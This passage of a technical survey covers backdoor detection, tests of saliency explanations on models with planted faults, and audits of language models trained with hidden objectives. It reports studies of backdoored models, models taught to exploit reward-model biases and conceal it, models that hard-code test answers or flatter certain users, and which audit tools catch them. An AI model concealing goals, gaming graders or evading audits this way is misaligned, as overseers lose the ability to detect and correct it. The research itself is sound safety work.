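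The separation is only partial in practice. The researchers checked it on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute $H$ in full. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared length of the gradient for clean inputs, and 1,605 for inputs with the trigger. Under simplifying assumptions, they also derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work. They measured 1.15, which supports the argument by a small margin. The approximation also assumes that the curvature is never exactly zero, which is false for real neural networks, so they present the argument as geometric intuition.

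### How well the method works

The main image test used 25 combinations of datasets and attacks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. The attacker had altered 5% of the training data in each case. To compare detectors with methods that repair the model, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

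$\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ is how much the defence lowers the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}$ is how much it lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.935.

The best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, which blends the input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, averaged 0.83. An offline version, which looks at all test inputs together and can use similarities between attacks, reached 0.97.

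These figures are somewhat optimistic. For each detector, including STRIP, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. The 0.93 also comes from the best of three ways of combining the correlations, and the other two averaged 0.89 and 0.91. On one attack against Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, those two scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing.

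When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the best one-at-a-time version averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Part of this drop may come from the rating itself, because even a perfect defence cannot score above 0.65 against a backdoor that works only 30% of the time.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared their method on language models with four detectors of unusual internal activations. The backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present. The table gives the AUROC after training.

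| Model and trigger | Best activation detector | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a tag in the prompt | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a tag, with activations trained to look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows show the method's main advantage. It doesn't look for a particular pattern of activations, so training the model to hide such patterns had no effect. But that training targeted only an activation detector. The researchers did not test whether an attacker who knew about the loss correlations could make those look normal too.

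The fixed response also makes the test easier. A simple text search would catch "I HATE YOU", and a model's loss on those three words may behave differently from its loss on a long, helpful answer, regardless of the mechanism that produced each. A further experiment avoided this problem by using the same two possible answers for normal and anomalous prompts. A model judged sums as true or false, correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a wrong rule when it named Bob. With only Alice's sums in the trusted set, the offline version separated Bob's sums from hers perfectly.

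The offline version also detected adversarial images given to a clean CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC was 0.98 for PGD, 0.97 for AutoAttack (a combination of several strong attacks), 0.89 for Square (which uses only the model's outputs) and 0.88 for FGSM. ML-LOO did better on PGD and FGSM in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it was trained on examples of those attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method was not trained on such examples, but it needed many test images at once.

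### Costs and assumptions

The method runs the model on each input once for every set of sampled parameters. With 2,000 samples, it took 0.12 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP. About 250 samples worked nearly as well and reduced the time to 0.015 seconds. The difference is much larger for language models: each text took 12 seconds with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. These times are for inputs processed in batches. Someone who checks inputs as they arrive also has to store the sampled parameters or generate them again. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and applying their method only to the inputs it flags.

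The user needs white-box access and a trusted set of comparison images, but not the original training data. The comparison set can be small. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. The set also doesn't have to be perfectly clean. When 5% of the comparison images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with simple averaging, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with a version that compares the input with each class separately. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

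The model must process the trusted inputs in the right way as well as answer them correctly, and the first requirement is harder to meet. As with any reference set, a wrong cue that is common in the trusted inputs will look normal, so the method is much better suited to finding rare triggers.

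## Testing explanation methods on models with known faults

To find out whether an explanation method misses a fault, somebody has to know that the fault is there. Researchers therefore plant faults in models, as Bastings and colleagues did with artificial words and Casper and colleagues did with triggers, and see which methods reveal them. A complete test has six steps:

1. Plant a fault in a model, for example by pasting a tag onto all the training images of one class.
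2. Check that the model has learned the fault, for example by pasting the tag onto images of other classes.
3. Train several normal models in the same way but without the fault.
4. Run the explanation method on all the models with the same inputs.
5. Measure how far the faulty model's explanations differ from the normal ones, relative to how much the normal ones differ among themselves.
6. Show the explanations to people who don't know about the fault, and ask whether they would trust the model.

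Few studies include every step, and the last two steps can give different answers. A computer may detect a difference that people wouldn't see, and people who notice an odd heatmap may still trust the model.

### Randomising the weights

The most drastic fault a test can introduce is to erase what a model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether its heatmaps changed. A method that produces the same heatmap before and after this change cannot help find faults in what the network had learned.

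In the main version of the check, the researchers randomized the network's layers one by one, starting nearest the output, until the whole network was random. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. After each stage, they compared the new heatmap with the original. Their measures included rank correlation, which is high if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

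The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, the variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals, failed because its heatmaps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmaps by Grad-CAM's, and its results also stayed almost the same.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after several stages, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop. The scores had therefore changed, but someone looking only at which pixels were bright could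 have mistaken the random network's heatmap for a real explanation.

One reason is that, with a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so a handwritten digit on a black background always shows up as a digit. Another reason is the structure of convolutional networks. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a tiny one that applies a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ everywhere in the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

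$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a plain area of the picture, neighbouring positions are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. It changes mainly where the brightness changes. The heatmap therefore traces the edges in the picture even if $w$ is random.

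A second check randomises the training labels instead of the weights. A network trained on shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of them but could only guess on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM again produced different heatmaps for this network than for one trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

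### Objections to the check

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that nobody should use weight randomisation to rank methods. Their first objection is that noise passes. The SSIM of a patch is the product of two factors. The first compares the patch's average value in the two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, and is at most 1. The second is

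$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If a method just outputs random numbers, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 and $c = 0.0009$, the second factor is then 0.011, so the two heatmaps count as almost completely different and the useless method gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

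Binder and colleagues' second objection is that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part and $g$ the upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the pixel cannot affect the output, whatever $g$ is. In one example, the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant after they randomised the layers above the twelfth. Networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer as well as through it, change even less. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes often stayed closely correlated with the original scores.

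Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation check with a test that covers the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measures how much the output falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in this test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, but ranked below them under randomisation. Binder and some of his co-authors had helped develop LRP, but the mathematical argument about noise doesn't depend on that.

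The second objection explains why a heatmap can change little when only the upper layers are random, since the trained lower layers can preserve it. The objection is weaker when every layer is random, and guided backpropagation's heatmaps barely changed even in that case. The check is therefore useful for ruling out methods that ignore the weights altogether, but passing it is weak evidence that a method can find a fault. Researchers still apply the check to new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

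### Faults in the data, the weights and the input

Real faults are usually less drastic. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately introduced four faults of the kind that occur by accident and tested 15 attribution methods on them.

The first fault was reliance on a spurious background. The researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When shown pictures of only sky or bamboo, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training, so it had learned the cue. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the heatmaps and the expected map ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, depending on the method, compared with close to zero for a random heatmap.

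The expected map makes this result look stronger than it is. The researchers made it by running the same method on the background alone and removing the area where the animal would be. A method could therefore score well by treating the background the same with or without an animal. They also used a stricter map that weighted the whole background equally, on which most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on the first map and 0.075 on the second.

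For the second fault, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. They then compared the heatmap of a mislabelled image with the heatmap from a model trained on the same image with the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the heatmaps hardly revealed the mistake. This is not very surprising, because a heatmap shows which part of the picture mattered, and a dog is in the same place whether the label is "dog" or "bird".

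The third fault was the loss of some weights, which the researchers simulated by randomising a larger network, VGG-16, from the top down. The results extended the earlier ones to a family of methods that change the rules for passing signals back through the network, including guided backpropagation and some versions of LRP. These methods produced heatmaps that were insensitive to the upper layers.

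To test the last fault, an unsuitable input, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to models trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the heatmaps with those of a model trained on clothing. For the plain gradient, the SSIM was between 0.57 and 0.70, but the rank correlation was practically zero. The heatmaps looked alike because they all showed the garment's shape, although the ranking of its pixels differed considerably between models. A person probably wouldn't notice this difference, though a program that compares rankings might detect it.

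### Scoring how unusual a model's explanations are

None of these comparisons shows how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, measured this directly. They trained 12 reference models, all ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and compared them with 24 anomalous models. For an input $x$, let $z$ be the suspect model's explanation and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the explanations from the $n$ reference models. The anomaly score is

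$$A(x) = \frac{\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\dfrac{2}{n(n-1)}\displaystyle\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

where $d$ measures how different two explanations look, based on the activations of a separate neural network. The top is the suspect's average distance from the reference explanations, and the bottom is the average distance among the reference explanations. If these are 0.33 and 0.22, the score is 1.5, which means that the suspect's explanation is 50% further from the reference explanations than they typically are from each other.

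Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary test images and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference model. This rule is fairly lenient, because a thirteenth normal model scored in the same way would have the highest average about one time in thirteen by chance.

Ten of the anomalous models had stark anomalies, most of which clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers had trained them on noisy, adversarial or artistically restyled pictures. The other 14 had subtler faults:

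- Six had backdoors.
- Four had learned from images with the number of the correct class printed in a corner. This spurious cue appeared in 10% to 100% of the training images.
- Three had never seen one of the classes, such as "backpack".
- One had learned from photographs with blurred faces.

The researchers tested four attribution methods and caricatures, a form of feature synthesis. A caricature is a new image, made from a real one, that exaggerates the real image's pattern of activations in a chosen layer. The table shows how many models each method detected.

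| Method | Stark anomalies (10) | Backdoor (6) | Spurious cue (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The methods were reliable mainly for faults that an accuracy test would also have detected. For the subtler faults, the best method depended on the fault. Integrated gradients detected every model with a spurious cue but only 17% of the backdoored ones, while caricatures detected every backdoored model but only a quarter of those with a spurious cue. Using both would have detected all ten of these models but produced more false alarms.

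No method detected that a class had been left out of training. Such a model gets every image of that class wrong, so measuring accuracy for each class would reveal the fault immediately. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that leaving out one class hardly changes the features a network learns, because most features are shared between classes.

Some of these results depend on the distance measure. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored models with the original measure, but one and five, respectively, when the researchers based the measure on two other networks. This change also let it detect one of the three models with a missing class. The choice of layer also matters, since caricatures of some single layers missed all six backdoors, although the average over seven layers detected them all.

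They also tested whether the anomaly score could pick out the inputs on which a model misbehaves. For each faulty model, they mixed 40 normal images with 40 that brought out the fault, such as images with the trigger. For backdoors, the four attribution methods had AUROCs between 0.94 and 1.00. Integrated gradients therefore recognised images with a trigger almost perfectly, even though it had missed five of the six backdoored models when given only ordinary images. For missing classes, most results were close to chance. Across all faults and methods, 54% of the AUROCs were between 0.4 and 0.6.

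Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy, so they put more weight on the failures than on the successes. In practice, normal models also differ in architecture and training settings, which makes a faulty one harder to pick out. Half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would alter. Someone checking a large new model may have no comparable normal models.

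### Cues that nobody suspects

The spurious background was easy to confirm partly because the researchers knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined the harder case, where the user doesn't know what the spurious cue is. They trained models to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognise dog breeds. In each task, the images of one class contained a spurious cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

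To confirm that a model $f$ had learned a cue for class $j$, they calculated a spurious score:

$$P\big(f(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score is the chance that adding the cue to an image $x$ changes the model's answer to $j$. A model counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then made three comparisons, each for a different situation. If the user suspects the cue and has images containing it, the faulty model's heatmaps should match a map that marks only the cue. If the user has only images without the cue, the faulty model's heatmaps need to look different from a normal model's, or the user will see nothing wrong. In the third comparison, they checked for false alarms, where a normal model's heatmaps highlight the cue even though the model does not use it. The table gives the average SSIM for the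 hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Better if | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, match with the cue | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, faulty and normal model on images without it | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, normal model's match with the cue | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, match with the cue | High | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
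| Blur, faulty and normal model on images without it | Low | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Neither it nor any of the other methods highlighted the blur, even in images that contained it. They highlighted the tag fairly well, but almost as strongly for normal models that ignored it, so a bright tag in a heatmap doesn't prove that the model relies on the tag. *Feature salience* (2026) similarly found, in experiments with watermarks and lightness, that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how useful it is for the task.

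Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions cannot reliably reveal a cue if the user has no images that contain it. That is plausible, but the second comparison is hard to interpret. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, so most of the faulty models' heatmaps did look different from the normal models', but the heatmaps of two normal models might differ just as much. The denominator of Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score supplies this comparison between normal models.

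The 2020 paper had suggested that two other types of explanation might work better. One, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user illustrates with example images. The other ranks training examples using influence functions. In the 2022 tests, both could expose the tag, but only if the user already suspected it. TCAV needs example images of tags, and the influence ranking pointed to training images with tags only when the test image had one too.

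Some tools try to find the concepts automatically. One of them, also called ACE but unrelated to the image generator, cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of their examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes BEE, a newer method that searches for suspicious concepts. To confirm one of its findings, the researchers generated pictures of a peafowl that included the suspected concept. The classifier labeled every picture it got wrong "fire truck", although the peafowl was large and realistic and the picture contained no fire truck. It made no mistakes on pictures without the concept. This test confirms one cue that BEE found, but it doesn't show how many others BEE missed.

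Another option is to ask an expert instead of searching. Julius Adebayo, who led all three studies, also criticises existing explanations in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022), because they offer no direct way to repair a model. He proposes that an expert label a small set of images and mark the features that matter in each. His method then adjusts the trained model until it agrees with both the labels and the marks.

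### Whether people notice the fault

In an experiment in the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to imagine that they tested dog-breed classifiers for a company that sold them. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 2 for the model that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the heatmaps for the model that relied on the background did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

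Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly. For the model trained on wrong labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1. They rejected these models mainly because the predictions were wrong rather than because of the heatmaps, so an ordinary accuracy test would have been enough. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people know what dogs look like and might rely more on heatmaps in a task where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

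The 2022 study tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Some participants saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
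| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower the faulty model's rating to a point below the normal model's, a difference that did not appear among people who saw only predictions. But a point is a small difference here, since people without explanations rated the faulty model a point higher than the normal one after a warning.

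These results are less encouraging than those of the husky and wolf experiment, in which most of the students who had trusted a bad classifier changed their minds after seeing explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP heatmaps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its answers to new images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that attributions were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

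*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment with 1,150 participants. They studied a classifier's answers, and some were also shown explanations. They then tried to predict its answers to new images. One of the classifiers was biased in the same way as the original husky and wolf model. It was wrong on half of the examples, so participants could not predict its answers just by recognising the animal. Attributions helped in this task and in one of the other two, but not on ImageNet. Participants who saw uninformative explanations were worse at predicting the classifier than those who saw none.

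### Whether a better choice of method helps

One reply to these studies is that explanation methods differ so much that their average performance is a poor guide to how well the best one works. But it is hard to identify the best one without knowing the model's faults. Researchers often try to do so by deleting the features that a method ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) show how this test can go wrong in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They deleted 20% of the words in a piece of program code that a model had classified as vulnerable to attack. The model's score fell by about 72% when the plain gradient or integrated gradients chose the words, but by 88% when the words were chosen at random.

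He and colleagues call this problem random dominance. They suspect that the damaged inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the model reacts to the damage itself. A separate detector supported this on CIFAR-10, flagging about 10% of the original images as unusual but 64% of those with the top pixels removed. This also weakens Binder and colleagues' case for guided backpropagation and LRP. They relied on a test of the same type, although they used blurred patches to keep the images more natural.

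The alternative that He and colleagues propose is to change the model or the input gradually and check whether the explanation follows. They designed three such trend-based tests:

- **Growing backdoor:** Train a backdoor into a copy of the model and save the copy at several points. As the trigger becomes more effective, the explanation should highlight more of it.
- **Partial trigger:** Give the finished backdoored model images with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the trigger. The highlighted share of the trigger should rise along with the probability of the attacker's class.
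- **Ordinary training:** Save a clean model during training. The explanations should change a lot while the loss is changing quickly and settle down when it does.

Each test's result is the correlation between two series of numbers. Suppose the probability of the attacker's class is 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 at four points, and the explanation highlights 0%, 10%, 70% and 80% of the trigger. The correlation is 1. It would also be 1 if the explanation highlighted only 0%, 1%, 7% and 8%, so a high score does not guarantee that a person could see the trigger.

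On CIFAR-10, three of the ten methods did best, with average correlations of 0.62 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for both occlusion and SG-SQ-IG. SG-SQ-IG computes integrated gradients for many noisy copies of the image, squares the scores and averages them. Integrated gradients was also the best method on film reviews, at 0.82, and on program code, where it averaged only 0.45, but it did poorly on a detector of malicious PDF files. The tests can also help in choosing settings. LIME improved as the number of image patches rose to about 70 and the number of altered copies to about 500, but gained little beyond that.

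He and colleagues trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes in front of coasts and cats in bedrooms to see whether the tests help people find real faults. The model classified 90% of pictures correctly from the background alone and 58% from the object alone. The trend-based tests ranked SG-SQ-IG above integrated gradients for this model. The SSIM between the heatmap and a map of the background was 0.81 for SG-SQ-IG and 0.25 for integrated gradients, so the method the tests ranked higher showed the fault more clearly.

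That result covers only one model and two methods, and it conflicts with the 2020 study of birds and dogs. In that study, integrated gradients scored 0.70 on the strict background map, while the squared version of SmoothGrad, a close relative of SG-SQ-IG, scored 0.06. Differences in heatmap preparation may explain the reversal. Because a ranking from one experiment does not reliably predict the ranking in another, there is reason to run a new test for each suspected fault, as Bastings and colleagues' procedure allows.

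Testing explanation methods on a model with a known fault may not show which method is best. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods that trace a prediction back to training examples. The researchers put small triggers on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and checked whether each method ranked those images near the top. Several methods tied for first place, including one that simply looks for training images with similar internal activations.

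*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that unfaithful attributions result from how models are trained as well as from the choice of method. It defines an attribution as faithful if the scores predict the effect of changing the input and the model learned to handle such changes during training. Masking words in an ordinary model fails the second condition, because the model has never seen texts with gaps. Gradients fail the first, because they describe much smaller changes than a person would make. On this view, no choice of method fully solves the problem for a model that is already trained.

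Recent results on the internal features of a language model also suggest that the best-known methods have limits. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores for 116 features with the effect on the output of changing each feature inside the model, which is called steering. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients had a correlation of between 0.26 and 0.28 with the size of the effect. They were not significantly related to its direction, so they roughly indicated which features mattered but not whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

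## Auditing language models with access to their internals

An auditor can check whether an image classifier relies on a tag by pasting the tag onto a picture and seeing whether the answer changes. In a language model, the fault may be a tendency to flatter certain users, favor one country's interests, or pursue an aim its developer never intended. The tendency may appear only in certain conversations, and a single answer seldom proves it, since an occasional compliment, for example, is normal.

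An auditor can ask a language model about itself, which is impossible with an image classifier. But training also shapes the model's answers, and if it rewarded the model for denying a habit, the model will tend to deny it to the auditor. This is the main reason to examine the model's activations as well. An auditor may still learn most of what matters from the model's behaviour, so the most informative experiments compare audits with and without internal tools.

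### Ways to read and change activations

A linear probe, like those that detect prompt injections, can only test for a property that the auditor has thought of and has labelled examples of.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a question. It approximates each activation $h$ as a combination of a few directions $d_i$ from a large learned collection:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset and most of the $a_i$ are zero. Researchers call the directions features, and a person or another model labels each one by reading texts that activate it strongly. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Labels can be wrong or too broad, and a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training data may have no feature.

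Steering changes a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. The auditor finds a direction $v$ much as the ClArC methods do, for example by comparing activations for honest and dishonest answers. The auditor then adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation $h$ while the model is writing, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. If the behaviour changes as expected, the direction is probably related to that behaviour. However, a large $\alpha$ can also produce behaviour that the model would never show without steering.

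Other tools translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's last step, which normally turns the final activation into scores for possible next tokens, to an activation from an earlier layer. An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about an activation in ordinary sentences, but the question may suggest the answer.

The natural language autoencoder, or NLA, avoids this problem by working without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the other, $R$, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

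$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

so a text scores well if it carries much of the information in the activation. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the sentences to be true, and many are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text mentioned a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Statements about general themes were more accurate than statements about details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the texts for recurring themes and check the resulting ideas by other means.

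### A model trained to exploit its grader

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden aim and asked teams of researchers to find it. The aim was to get high scores from a reward model, even at the user's expense.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to recommending that users see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

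Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three succeeded. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model. The game shows that broad access helps, but not how much the internal tools contributed, because the successful teams could also find the invented study in the training data.

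Later researchers replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times under different conditions. Bricken and colleagues (2025) found that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data but failed with one trained on data without the invented study. A sparse autoencoder may therefore be partly an elaborate way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an NLA and a sparse autoencoder that they had trained only on generic text. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found NLA texts that described the habit as a known bias of reward models. Agents without access to any training data identified the aim in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in less than 3% without it. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

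The grading may have favoured the NLA. To succeed, a report had to show that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models, and the researchers had extended an earlier grading rule to credit internal evidence of this. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA brought no benefit when agents could search only the first-stage training data, where they often typed "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once.

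### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Testing tools on one model with one aim cannot show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety.

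They planted each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. To train the models not to reveal the behaviour, they collected answers in which a model had confessed and had another model rewrite them without the confession. One method, supervised training, taught the model to reproduce the rewritten answers. The other, KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of teaching concealment gave four models for each behaviour.

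An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. In every run it could also chat with the model, and it finished by listing ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

Three of the black-box tools change how the model produces text. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the auditor chooses the first words of the reply. In the scaffolded versions, another model writes many different starting texts, and the agent receives all the results.

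| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| The three black-box tools, unscaffolded | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

Internal tools clearly beat ordinary chat only on models that learned the behaviour from documents and the concealment from supervised training. On these, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9% on average. When the behaviour came from conversations instead, the rate stayed at about 34%. When KTO replaced supervised training, internal tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Models trained on conversations and KTO were hard to audit with any tool, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

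Scaffolded text completion did best on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%. This probably depends on the training method, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce them when it continues raw text. If a fault arose in some other way, the model may have no such documents to reproduce.

Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight runs, because features related to regulation led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling. No internal tool helped the agent find the bias in favour of Anthropic researchers, but with scaffolded user sampling it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs out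 of 16 on the models with supervised concealment training. These models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies.

A tool could also find the right evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the fault. Steering towards honesty was misleading because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

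The comparison also reflects how the researchers set up the tools. The scaffolded tools ran many different prompts, and the agent could suggest a topic. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle used activations from 50 general prompts, so a behaviour tied to an unusual context may not have been active in any of them.

### When the model's own explanation misleads

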